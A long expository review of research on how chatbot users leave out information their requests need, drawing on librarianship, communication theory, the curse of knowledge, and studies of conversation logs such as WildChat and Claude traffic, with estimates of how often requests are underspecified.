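# How ordinary users underspecify what they want from AI systems: the field evidence

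## What is an underspecified request, and why do people make them?

An underspecified request omits information the assistant needs in order to give this user a good result. The assistant is typically a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. Users can type anything into the chatbot in everyday language, and it will nearly always reply, even if they haven't said enough. People also leave things out when they talk to each other. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), a study of how language models perform when instructions arrive piece by piece, cites earlier linguistics and communication research that treats underspecification as a common feature of human language.

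An assistant asked to "recommend a laptop" cannot know from those words how much the person can spend, whether they need the machine for spreadsheets or film editing, whether they will carry it around, or which country they shop in. Any laptop it names is a guess about all of these. "Help me work on this text", with three paragraphs pasted underneath, is harder still. The assistant doesn't know who will read the text or whether the user wants the commas corrected, a rewrite, or an opinion. The user may not even have decided whether the text should be a formal complaint or a friendly letter, in which case there is no answer yet for the assistant to find.

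### Ambiguous wording, missing detail, unformed goal

An ambiguous request can be read in two or more ways. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses an example from the Marx Brothers in which Groucho tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones, and Chico, taking "meet" to mean an appointment rather than an introduction, agrees and asks where. Similarly, a chatbot user who asks "How do I get rid of the mouse?" could mean the animal or the computer device. A request with a missing detail describes a clear task but leaves out a fact, constraint or preference the system needs, such as the budget for a laptop. When the goal is unformed, the user has not yet decided what they want, so there is no existing answer for the system to uncover.

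The distinction matters because the three cases are not equally easy to notice and need different remedies. Ambiguity "tends to declare itself", as Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, because the competing readings are there in the request. A missing detail is harder to notice because nothing in the request points to it. The user can rarely know what the model lacks, and the model can fill in a value of its own without saying so and still give a confident answer. If the conversation goes on, every later turn builds on that value, and the user may see the mistake only in the final answer, or may never see it.

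Missing details are easier to notice when the complete request is available, as a small check in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) illustrates. The researchers created the test requests by removing details from complete ones. Two people read 100 of the shortened requests and judged whether each called for a clarifying question, meaning a question the assistant asks the user to learn what is missing. They said yes for at least 96 percent of the milder cases and all of the vaguest. But they could see the complete request as they judged, while an assistant in real use receives only the short one.

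Missing detail can be defined exactly. *QuestBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can identify the one fact they lack, represents a request as a set of variables, constraints that relate them, some known values, and a target, which is the answer the user wants. Huang and colleagues extend this scheme to several missing facts. A request is underspecified if the combinations of values that fit the constraints and the known facts don't all give the same answer. For example, if someone says only that an animal can swim, it could be a penguin or a dolphin. The degree of underspecification, *k*, is the smallest number of further facts guaranteed to settle the answer, whatever those facts turn out to be. If the animal could be a shark, dolphin, penguin or turtle, *k* is three (whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers), although learning that it has gills would be enough to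 identify the shark.

Choosing a laptop roughly fits the same scheme, since budget, use and weight are variables, and different values lead to different machines. The scheme cannot represent an unformed goal, because it requires a target that has a value and enough facts somewhere to determine that value. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they built every one of their problems to be solvable by asking, whereas in practice some gaps remain whatever evidence one gathers. A user who has not decided what the letter is for has no such value to give. Asked "Which did you mean?", they either have no answer or make one up on the spot and regret it later.

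(Both of these works keep the word "underspecified" for missing detail alone and set ambiguity apart from it. The broader sense, which takes in all three cases, suits the study of ordinary users better, since one short message can easily have all three problems at once.)

A user who types "recommend a laptop" may have a budget in mind and not mention it, or may never have thought about a budget. The words are the same either way, so researchers cannot tell the two cases apart from a conversation log, a record of real exchanges between users and an assistant.

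### What librarians found at the reference desk

Librarians have long dealt with underspecified requests. *Why Librarians Ask Before They Answer* (Goldin, 2026) traces their approach to 1876, when Samuel Swett Green, who ran the public library in Worcester, Massachusetts, told his colleagues that catalogues were not enough and that they should talk to their readers. The reference interview grew out of this advice. In it, the librarian responds to a reader's question by asking more questions until the need behind it is clear.

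The best-known account of why people struggle to say what they need is Robert Taylor's 1968 paper, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*. Taylor describes a person at the library desk who has to explain "not something he knows, but rather something he does not know". He sets out four levels a need passes through before it becomes a question. The visceral need is a vague dissatisfaction, probably without words. The conscious need is a rambling mental description. The formalized need is a rational statement of the question. The compromised need is what the librarian hears, after the person has recast the question to suit what the library's files seem able to deliver.

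The laptop request can be traced through Taylor's levels. At the visceral level, the user is irritated by evenings spent waiting for photographs to open. Next, they wonder whether the computer is too old, the internet connection is at fault, or they should delete some pictures. With luck, they then work out that they need a computer that can handle forty thousand photographs and costs less than a month's rent. But they type only "recommend a laptop" into the chat window. Taylor's inquirers trimmed their questions to fit a card catalogue. A chatbot can handle the rambling version, but many people may still trim out of habit, since years of using search engines have taught them to type a few keywords.

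Taylor says the librarian's job is to work back from the compromised question to the formalized need and, if possible, to the conscious one. From long taped interviews with librarians, he found that they try to learn five things: the subject, the person's purpose, the person's background, how the question maps onto the library's files, and what sort of answer the person will accept. He considers purpose probably the most critical. He reports that people frequently cannot define what they want, but can say why they need it. In one of his cases, a request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into research for a company proposal on commercial aviation. In another, someone wanted to verify that a place existed, and the librarian ended up searching for information on rat repellents.

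Both of those requests look specific. A test for ambiguous wording would not flag a request for a copy of a named magazine. According to Taylor, people ask very specific questions partly because they are ashamed to show their ignorance.

Pikas (2007), in *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, re-examined Taylor's study and found that it reports little about its methods, and nothing about how he chose the librarians or analysed what they told him. She also points out that the four levels, the widely cited part, came from an earlier article of his, which partly credits them to someone else, and not from the interviews. The levels are therefore a useful model, while the five kinds of information and the rat repellents example rest on what working librarians said. Those librarians served engineers and scientists, whom Taylor describes as highly motivated and critical. If such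 people regularly opened with the wrong question when asking about their own work, the general public would be unlikely to do better.

### How two people manage with so little

Most talk between people is full of gaps and works anyway. Clark and Brennan explain this by common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that two speakers share and know they share, and by grounding, the work speakers do to establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. Communication requires both an utterance from one person and evidence from the other of having understood it. In one of their recorded exchanges, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she answers "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, he has not managed to ask his question until he says "yeah".

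People in conversation need to understand each other only to a degree "sufficient for current purposes", and they share the work of getting there. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) argue in *Referring as a collaborative process* that the two sides try to minimise their joint effort, whereas older theories assumed that each speaker tries to compose a message that is complete and clear from the start. Speakers knowingly use inadequate phrases ("what's-his-name") and count on help. When one speaker stalls at "That tree has, uh, uh", the other supplies "tentworms", which is faster than leaving the first to find the word alone.

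A person who types "help me work on this text" does something very similar, offering a rough opening and leaving the partner to do its share. But when typing, the user can't see a raised eyebrow or hear an "mm?" in the middle of a sentence, so they must judge whether they were understood mostly from the next turn. Clark and Brennan count a relevant reply as good evidence that the listener has understood, and between people it usually is. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs caution that a listener who simply carries on may not have noticed a misunderstanding, or may be pretending to have understood. When a chatbot replies at once with a tidy list of five laptops, the user gets the same signal that, from a person, would mean "I know enough to help you".

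### Why the gap is hard to see from the user's side

Joint effort explains why people start with too little on purpose. It does not explain why they so often believe they have said enough. For that there is the curse of knowledge: someone who knows a thing finds it hard to imagine the judgement of someone who does not. The economists Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured it with company earnings. They had 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and forecast each one's profit per share for 1980. Other students then saw the same reports with the true 1980 figure added, and had to guess what the first group had forecast. Ideally they would have ignored the figure. The researchers describe what they did instead with a simple formula:

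guess = *w* × (true figure) + (1 − *w*) × (the uninformed group's forecast)

A *w* of zero means no bias, and a *w* of one means acting as if everybody knew what you know. The students' guesses gave values in between. Paying students for accuracy did not get rid of the bias, and telling them the right answer after each company made no clear difference. Having them trade on their guesses in a small market cut the bias by about half.

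One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, suggests how this works. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that a takeover had cost it about 30 cents a share in 1979 and would cost less the next year. A reader who already knows the $3.66 notices that remark and assumes anyone would have added the 30 cents back, but a reader who doesn't know it has little reason to single the remark out. In much the same way, a user who has spent a week worrying about money can read "recommend a laptop" as if it mentioned the budget. Applying the result to requests is an inference, since nobody in the experiment wrote one. The students were also trying to picture what others did not know, and earned money for getting it right, whereas few people typing into a chatbot try to do this at all.

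People also know some things that they can't put into words even when they try. *Alignment Has a Fantasia Problem* (Jo, De Simone and colleagues, 2026) lists this tacit knowledge, an idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, among the reasons people give AI systems so little information. For example, people recognise the right tone for a letter when they see it but can't describe it beforehand. Practice can even make a task harder to describe. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of telling someone how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. Anybody can make the sandwich, but nearly everybody leaves out steps when explaining how, because they rely on making it to remind them of the steps.

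The "gulf of envisioning" in the title of Subramonyam and colleagues' paper is the distance between what a person first intends and a prompt that anticipates what the model could do with it. Older software spared people much of this difficulty because its controls showed what it could do, as a calculator's keys do. Designers could assume that users had already formed an intention, and focus on whether they could find the right button. A chatbot gives users an empty text box, which doesn't show them what is possible. The paper divides the problem into three gaps. In the capability gap, the user cannot say how the task should be done. Cutting two pages down to one, for example, takes dozens of choices about what to keep, which a human writer makes along the way without listing them. The instruction gap is about wording, since small changes in a prompt can produce quite different results. The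 intentionality gap appears after the reply, when a user who stated only a goal and skipped the planning has no standard of their own for judging the draft.

The paper's running example is "Write a toast for Taylor", a friend who is retiring. A user who has thought about the party knows that the toast should last five minutes and mention golf, and will notice if the golf is missing. One who hasn't will see a fluent toast and have trouble saying whether it could be better. The paper warns that such a user may settle on the first draft and make only small changes. It also cites an old study of artists drawing still lifes, in which those who spent time handling and rearranging the objects produced more original pictures. This suggests that working out what one wants is part of the work. The gulf is a theory, supported by earlier psychology and a close look at three existing interfaces, and the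 paper does not measure how often users experience it. It is still the best account of the unformed goal. The curse of knowledge cannot explain that problem, because people can't overestimate how obvious their wishes are before they have any.

### Saying less can be the sensible choice

A short request can be reasonable. Clark and Brennan point out that planning a sentence takes effort, describing something unfamiliar takes more, and typing is slower than speech, so people use fewer words at a keyboard. Subramonyam and colleagues add that a generic toast is good enough for many purposes, and that someone who only needs a passable answer may have no reason to plan.

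A model's guesses are also often right. Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized language model multiple-choice medical cases with most of the patient's details withheld. It still chose the correct option in roughly 60 to 70 percent of them, compared with 86 to 91 percent when it had full details. Exam-style questions with listed answers are very different from a real person describing a pain, but the results show how much a model can fill in from general knowledge.

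A detail is worth typing when the effort of typing it is less than the chance that the assistant will guess wrong multiplied by the trouble a wrong guess would cause. For a birthday rhyme, almost no detail is worth typing. But users have poor estimates of both the chance and the trouble. The curse of knowledge makes a wrong guess seem less likely than it is, and how much trouble it would cause is hard to judge when the answer doesn't show that a detail was missing. Users may also be relying on shared context that a friend would have but a chatbot lacks.

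Underspecified requests matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people actually want, because what people ask for can differ from what they want. Taylor distinguished a command, which names a specific item the person has already decided will meet the need, from a question, which describes an area of doubt and stays open to negotiation. An assistant that follows the literal request treats everything as a command. A student who asks it for the solutions to a problem set will get them, even if the student needed to understand the material. Jo and colleagues consider acting on a prompt before the user's goal has formed to be an alignment failure in itself, however good the output looks.

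An assistant that literally followed the advice of one of Taylor's librarians, to be "eternally suspicious" of what people ask for, would be unbearable. It would also be presumptuous, since people who ask for *Aviation Week* sometimes want exactly that. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that we need both easier ways for people to steer models and models that understand people better. Even a model that understood people very well would have little evidence of what a user wants at the start of a conversation, because a guest who needs a toast in five minutes and a friend who would happily spend an evening on it can type the same four or five words.

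## Where does the evidence come from, and whom does it describe?

To measure how often people leave out something that matters, a researcher needs requests that people made for their own purposes and a way to know what those people needed. Few sources provide both. Conversation logs contain such requests but usually don't show what the person needed, which researchers do know in controlled studies because they set the task. Each log also covers a particular group of people who had a particular reason to be in it.

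### How people end up in a log

Much of the research on everyday chatbot use relies on WildChat, a public log of conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) built it by putting two free chatbots online, one running on GPT-3.5 and the other on GPT-4. Anyone could use them without an account if they let the researchers record and publish the conversation. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers collected just over a million conversations in 68 languages from about 205,000 internet addresses. Other researchers can read every request in full and check claims about the log, which they can't do with a company's own data.

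The offer also affected who used the chatbots. They were on Hugging Face, a site where programmers share AI models, so *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) guesses that the users were more technical and more "online" than average. It still calls WildChat probably the best public dataset. A free service that needs no account also suits people who want to hide what they ask for. *Trust No Bot* (2024) raises the possibility that people took their more sensitive or forbidden requests there, and at least one of two automatic filters flagged about one in ten user messages as toxic, mostly for sexual content. *Clio* (2024), a paper from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, found that a large share of WildChat conversations asked for a prompt to use in Midjourney, an image generator.

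LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public log of a million conversations, comes from a website where visitors could try out and compare 25 different models. *Clio* found more prompts there that test what a model can do or will refuse to do. People who are testing a model don't need the answer for anything else, so they have little reason to ask a precise question. A log with many such prompts could make people look more careless than they are when they want something from the model.

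Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ShareChat*, object that people who know researchers are recording them may behave differently. They collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links, which they found with the help of the Internet Archive. These conversations average 4.6 turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), compared with 2.5 in the original WildChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Yan and colleagues take the greater length as a sign that their log captures richer use, but it could also be an effect of sharing. People presumably post a conversation because it was useful, funny or alarming, and rarely post one that shows an ordinary misunderstanding.

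Complete chat histories avoid both problems. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to export their complete ChatGPT histories, which totaled 202,590 conversations. The researchers began collecting in December 2025, and the conversations go back to December 2022, so participants wrote most of them before they could have heard of the study. A program on each participant's own computer removed names and contact details before the upload.

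These participants are not typical either. They came from Clickworker, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Two thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella say that their figures describe this group and not the four countries. The median participant had 60 conversations, but the average was 162, so a minority of heavy users strongly affect any percentage of conversations. In most logs, for the same reason, the share of conversations that show a behavior can be very different from the share of people who show it.

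Other projects have collected histories in similar ways. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses 825,000 interactions from 300 people who obtained their records through their rights under European data-protection law. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 paid volunteers in the United States. In the largest panel, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, 73,852 people in the United States shared their ChatGPT conversations over twelve months, but its website publishes only totals.

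### How unusual WildChat is

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with the logs of Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, from April to September 2024. Most people used Copilot on only a few days, so a random sample would have contained few heavy users. The researchers instead sampled about 250 people who had used it on one day, about 250 who had used it on two days, and so on up to fifty or more. The sample contained 11,905 users and 812,650 conversations. A language model labelled the subject and purpose of each conversation in both logs.

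People who used WildChat only occasionally resembled Copilot's heavy users more than its light users. Among people active on ten days or fewer, creative writing accounted for 21.6 percent of WildChat use and 3.5 percent of Copilot use, and programming for 14.5 percent and 5.1 percent respectively. Home and car, travel, and food together made up about 11 percent of Copilot use but under 3 percent of WildChat use. Hicke and Tomlinson compared the full range of subjects using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. WildChat's divergence was 0.28 from Copilot's light users and 0.19 from its heavy users.

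WildChat contains relatively few household requests where a good answer depends on a budget, a date or a taste. Copilot's heavy users also wrote longer sentences, and the model more often classified their tasks as complete. If heavy users also include more of the necessary detail in their requests, WildChat will overstate how well the general public specifies what it wants. This is a guess, because a long sentence can still leave out the budget.

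Another problem is that much of the later release, WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025, isn't conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson counted a conversation as templated if it was one of at least a hundred that began with the same 500 characters, and 39 percent of the dataset met that definition. The most common template appears about 200,000 times and instructs the model to play a character called Zexy in a gaming group's chat. Somebody had evidently connected software to the free chatbot. Most of this traffic arrived after August 2024, so the researchers left those months out of their main analysis.

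Templates can badly distort a simple average. In the first release of WildChat, the average user message was 296 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). In the later release, Yan and colleagues counted an average of 1,993. The averages for ShareChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M are 135 and 70. The 1,993 figure probably reflects mostly text generated by software, so it is poor evidence that ordinary people write detailed requests.

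Copilot is also an imperfect baseline. It is part of a search engine, and simple factual lookups made up 62 percent of its conversations at the start of the period and 49 percent at the end. The sample covers only its English-language interface. Hicke and Tomlinson also had to treat each internet address in WildChat as one person, which is wrong when a household shares a connection or someone moves from home to a café. This weakens their comparisons between light and heavy WildChat users, but it doesn't affect the overall difference between the two logs.

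WildChat looks casual compared with some logs and serious compared with others. Anthropic (2026) describes it as more casual and creative than the traffic on Claude. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified most of WildChat's Australian conversations as work-related, whereas OpenAI reports that over 70 percent of consumer ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collects several of these figures, cautions against treating any one log as "AI use" in general. Comparing two logs doesn't solve this problem, because they can differ in several ways at once. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compares ShareChat with WildChat and acknowledges that any contrast between them mixes differences in how the conversations were gathered, where the users live and which models they used.

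### Company logs that outsiders can't read

The companies have by far the largest logs, but they choose what to count. According to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*, OpenAI's main usage study left out business and education accounts, people under 18, people who weren't logged in, and people who had opted out of having their conversations used for training. This excludes some of the most casual users, as well as schoolchildren who use ChatGPT for homework. *AI Fiction in the Wild* points out that recent reports from OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention erotic conversations, although other evidence shows that people have them.

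Guo's article for MIT Technology Review, *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, describes an attempt to check AI companies' figures independently. The AI Observatory, a project by researchers at Stanford, MIT and other institutions, pooled 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models. The conversations came from seven earlier datasets, all collected with the users' consent. Anka Reuel, who co-leads the project, says of the companies' figures that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Pooling lets researchers see use across companies, which no single company's report does, but it can't remove the selection bias in the original datasets. The 5,000 people who agreed to take part are also few compared with the hundreds of millions in a company's logs.

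In spring 2026 Anthropic tried another approach and let three outside groups use its logs to study questions of their own. One group, at Stanford, studied 249,834 conversations from the Claude website, including how vaguely people phrase their requests (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*). Anthropic's contracts let it review the work for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and information that could help people break its usage policies, but otherwise gave it no say over the findings. The researchers never saw a conversation. They used Anthropic Insights, a tool formerly called Clio, which turns a question into a percentage.

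1. The researchers write a facet, a question with instructions for answering it. For "language specificity", the instruction is to rate the user's wording from 1 for a vague, high-level goal up to the top of the scale for precise, technical or tightly constrained language.
2. A Claude model reads each conversation and answers the question.
3. The tool groups the answers. Ratings need only counting. If the question was open, such as what the user wanted, the tool gathers similar answers into clusters and writes a description of each.
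4. After a privacy review, the researchers receive the categories, their sizes, and tables that cross one facet with another.

If the model gave 50,000 of 250,000 conversations a rating of 1, the researchers would see "20 percent". This is the share of conversations that received a particular answer from the model, and wording the question differently can produce a very different figure. Rutgers University reports that 10 percent of conversations in its panel are mainly about health and medicine. The figure was 22 percent when a classifier looked specifically for health in every conversation and counted emotional support as health. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who sees only one may get the wrong idea.

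Shao and colleagues tested their facets on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. For each facet, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with the model's. At first the model was right 56 percent of the time. They then reworded the instructions until it got everything right on those same conversations, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would do on new ones. Ten conversations is also a small sample. Even on ten new conversations, a model that is right three times out of four would get a perfect score about once in eighteen tries.

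They then ran the facets on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how evenly the labels spread across the categories, using normalised entropy:

*H*<sub>norm</sub> = −(Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>) / log *K*

Here *K* is the number of categories and *p*<sub>i</sub> the share of conversations in category *i*. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly. The facets that Shao and colleagues report scored between 0.75 and 0.80. This check can detect a facet that puts every conversation in one category, but not incorrect labels, since labels assigned at random would score close to 1.

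At this stage they also widened the specificity scale from five points to six, to stop the model from defaulting to the middle. That kind of change can move an average even if people write as they did before. When the paper presents the results, it describes the scale as 1 to 5, which makes the averages harder to interpret.

Nobody can read the Claude conversations a facet runs on to check whether its labels make sense, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes errors hard to catch. Its own staff reword their questions many times over several weeks, but the outside groups couldn't, because every new dataset needed another privacy review. Anthropic also admits that some questions that worked well on WildChat "produced misleading categories" when applied to Claude traffic. A rating scale tuned on requests for short poems, where "Write something sad" may be all the instruction needed, could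 go wrong on contracts and spreadsheets.

Another group in the programme, the nonprofit METR, had a better way of checking. It asked Claude to estimate how long tasks would take people without AI, and found that the estimates correlated with times recorded in an earlier study of software developers. Researchers usually can't make a similar comparison for underspecified requests, because no one recorded what the users had in mind.

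### Judging what isn't there

A log records only what a person typed, so a reader has to guess what the person wanted before deciding that something is missing. This is harder when the request is vague. Later messages sometimes show what the user wanted, as when one replies "no, under £500". But about 59 percent of conversations in the original WildChat end after a single exchange, and in the Rutgers panel, only 19 percent of political conversations contained any reaction to ChatGPT's answer. A user who stops replying may be satisfied, may have given up, or may be fixing the text themselves elsewhere.

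One way to see how much guessing a label involves is to have two people label the same conversations separately. Researchers usually report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Raters tend to agree well on what a conversation is about, but much less on what the user wanted or whether they got it.

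| What the labellers judged | Who was compared | κ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a message in ShareChat | Two people | 0.70 | Yan and colleagues |
| Area of Australian life a WildChat conversation concerned | People and a model | 0.72 | Ma and colleagues |
| Whether a model had correctly identified a user's intention in ShareChat | Three people, in pairs | 0.21 to 0.53 | Yan and colleagues |
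| Whether the user's task in WildChat was completed | Two people | 0.25 | Hicke and Tomlinson |
| Whether the user's task in WildChat was completed | A model and each of those people | 0.29 and 0.12 | Hicke and Tomlinson |

The κ values for intentions are low even though all three annotators gave the same verdict in 86 percent of cases. They judged nearly all of the model's answers correct, and when one label is that common, chance agreement is high and κ falls even if people rarely disagree.

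The disagreement over completed tasks is harder to explain away. Hicke and Tomlinson labelled 254 conversations themselves and agreed on 157, or 62 percent. They would have agreed on about 49 percent by chance, so κ was 0.25. In more than half of their disagreements, one had written "completed" and the other "not completed". These were mostly conversations without a concrete task, such as a user typing "Hi" and the chatbot asking how it could help. They had deliberately included many conversations that the model had labelled incomplete, and they estimate that on an ordinary sample one of them would agree with the model 72 percent of the time and the other 81 percent. But they concluded that the model's "completion" label mostly reflected how concrete the task was. If a study used the label to test whether vague requests fail more often, its measure of failure would partly be a measure of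 vagueness.

None of these figures covers missing details, where labellers would have to agree on something the user didn't write. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of US workers about what they use AI for. It found that measures based on chat logs put too many conversations into generic activities common to many occupations. The logs probably lack the context needed to classify them, because someone who asks for "an email to a client" seldom adds that they are a roofer. A request can also look incomplete in a log when the assistant had all it needed, because some assistants remember earlier conversations.

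Even routine cleaning can remove ambiguous requests from a dataset. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 English WildChat conversations after excluding those that the dataset's tags marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable. The last group included inputs "too ambiguous to categorize". Excluding them is reasonable in a study of how conversations fail, but any count of ambiguous requests from the same sample would be too low.

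In a controlled study, the researcher can know what a request left out. One method is to give participants a brief, such as finding a laptop for a student who has £600 and travels a lot, and check how much of it they tell the chatbot. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* instead took complete requests and deleted parts of them. A third method uses a simulated user, a language model that plays the person and has information the chatbot lacks. All three methods set the goal before the conversation starts, so they can't show how people behave when they haven't decided what they want. Participants with a brief may also copy its wording, and they won't have to use the laptop they choose. When people bring their own tasks, the stakes are real and the goals may be undecided, but the researcher has to ask them what they wanted, and some will have worked it out only after reading the chatbot's answer.

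## How often do real requests leave out something that matters?

Published estimates range from 18 to 82 percent of requests. Some of this variation comes from differences in users and assistants, but most comes from what the researchers counted. Extra detail would improve many requests, but far fewer are impossible to answer well without it. The number of requests whose missing details visibly cause trouble later in the conversation is different again. In nearly every study, researchers used a language model to judge the requests.

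### One set of prompts, two answers

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 3,580 prompts from five collections that researchers use to test language models. Of these prompts, 2,500 came from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. Each prompt could receive several labels. GPT-4o marked 18 percent as incomplete, meaning they lacked essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?" It marked 76 percent as open-ended, meaning they had several possible detailed answers, 19 percent as subjective, and 2 percent as ambiguous.

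The researchers also had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro classify whether each prompt needed more context before a model could respond. All three classified 1,881 prompts, or 53 percent, as needing it. That is almost three times the earlier share for the same prompts, and both classifications can be reasonable. For example, one user wanted help making a pumpkin pie for the first time. A standard recipe answers that request, so arguably nothing essential is missing, but it wouldn't suit someone who can't eat dairy or has less than an hour.

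Models told to look for missing context may find it everywhere. After the researchers dropped every follow-up question that any of the three models rated unimportant, an average of nine per prompt remained. They showed the questions for 154 prompts to 251 people recruited online, who judged about 76 percent of the questions important, so most of the gaps were probably real. But it is easy to call a question important when someone else has to answer it, and few people would answer nine questions to get help making a pie.

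### Strict and generous judges

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) reports an even higher figure, with GPT-4o labelling more than 75 percent of 500 WildChat questions as underspecified. Much of this comes from the sample, which contains only English messages of 15 to 100 characters that end in a question mark. A hundred characters is a little over one line of text, so a message with a second sentence explaining the user's situation was probably too long to be included.

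The test was also strict, because a question passed only if GPT-4o judged that it could give a concrete answer without guessing the user's intent. Kirsten and colleagues give "Why do people lie?" as an example of an underspecified question, since the answer could be psychological, social or philosophical. That definition suits their purpose, which is to find out whether models show people the full range of valid answers. But it is far too broad to measure how often requests go wrong, because most people who ask why people lie would be happy with an answer that covers a bit of all three.

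Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, separated serious gaps from minor ones. They used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to help train an open-source chatbot. They sampled 600 English requests of at least three words, and GPT-4 sorted them into three groups:

- severely underspecified, if it is difficult to give a high-quality response without some important missing factor
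- slightly underspecified, if less important factors are missing but a high-quality response is still possible
- sufficient, if the request covers all the important factors

Herlihy and colleagues found that 142 requests (24 percent) were severely underspecified, 349 (58 percent) were slightly underspecified and 108 (18 percent) were sufficient, with one labelling error. By this count, about four in five requests leave something out, but only about one in four leaves out something the assistant needs. In one severe case, someone asks for places to park near 72nd Street. In another, someone writes that a friend barely talks to them anymore and they don't know why. A clarifying question might get the first person to name the city, but the second person may not have the missing information either.

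Herlihy and colleagues checked GPT-4 on artificial requests for films, gifts and plants, controlling how many of the user's wishes each one revealed. They counted a request as severe if it revealed no more than one. GPT-4 caught only 28 of the 202 severe cases (14 percent), including one of 99 among film requests. These results don't establish whether the 24 percent it flagged among real requests is too low or too high. A judge that catches 14 percent of severe cases and rarely flags anything else could not flag 24 percent of any sample, even one made up entirely of severe cases, so GPT-4 must have behaved differently on the real requests. The rule for the artificial requests was also crude, since "recommend a comedy" reveals a single wish and is easy to answer.

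*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* gives a newer and higher figure, reporting that over half of 5,000 requests to a commercial assistant lacked critical information. The claim appears only once, in the introduction, and the paper does not explain what made information critical, how the researchers chose the requests, or who or what judged them.

The paper's only related evidence is its account of how the researchers found complete requests for their benchmark. They started with about 100,000 English requests to a commercial assistant from users who had agreed to share their data. Length limits and a safety filter removed 48.7 percent. Language models then removed another 39.3 percent, which were greetings, test messages and anything that relied on earlier conversation. The remaining 12 percent were checked for detail. Those with too little detail made up 6.1 percent of the original pool, or 51 percent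 of the requests checked. In the end, 5 percent of the original pool remained.

That 51 percent is close to the "over half" in the introduction, though the paper doesn't connect them. The 51 percent also measures something slightly different, because the researchers wanted requests with enough detail that they could delete some of it. A short question such as "How tall is Everest?" could fail that test without lacking anything.

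Model judges can also mistake a difficult question for an underspecified one. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?*, Huang, Barlacchi and Pezzelle (2026) had a small model classify questions from four standard tests of factual knowledge, rather than requests to an assistant. The model flagged 16 to 53 percent of the questions as underspecified, depending on the test. One flagged question was who developed the first effective vaccine against the disease that killed the father of a famous Hungarian composer born in 1811. The composer is Franz Liszt, and the question leaves out nothing a well-read person would need, but the model flagged it because accounts differ on what killed Liszt's father. On questions that already had trusted labels, the model was right 71 to 77 percent of the time.

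### A quarter of a million conversations with Claude

Shao and colleagues have by far the largest sample, 249,834 conversations selected at random from those that free and paying users had on the Claude website between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic first removed the conversations that broke its usage policies, which were fewer than 5 percent. The sample leaves out Claude Code and Anthropic's other agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools.

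A Claude model rated how specific each user's language was. The average score was 2.74 and the most common was 2, meaning the user gave a general direction and some context but little precision. The paper's main text gives the scale as 1 to 5 and its appendix gives it as 1 to 6. The appendix is almost certainly right, because the paper reports six groups of conversations for this scale.

On the six-point scale, a 3 means that key constraints are still missing and a 4 means that the user has mentioned them. The paper doesn't report how many conversations scored 3 or lower, but its averages set a minimum. If *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>6</sub> are the shares of conversations with each score, then

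*p*<sub>2</sub> + 2*p*<sub>3</sub> + 3*p*<sub>4</sub> + 4*p*<sub>5</sub> + 5*p*<sub>6</sub> = 2.74 − 1 = 1.74

Because 2 is the most common score, *p*<sub>2</sub> is at least as large as *p*<sub>4</sub>. The left side is therefore at least 4 × (*p*<sub>4</sub> + *p*<sub>5</sub> + *p*<sub>6</sub>), so at most 43.5 percent of conversations scored 4 or above, and at least 56 percent scored 3 or lower.

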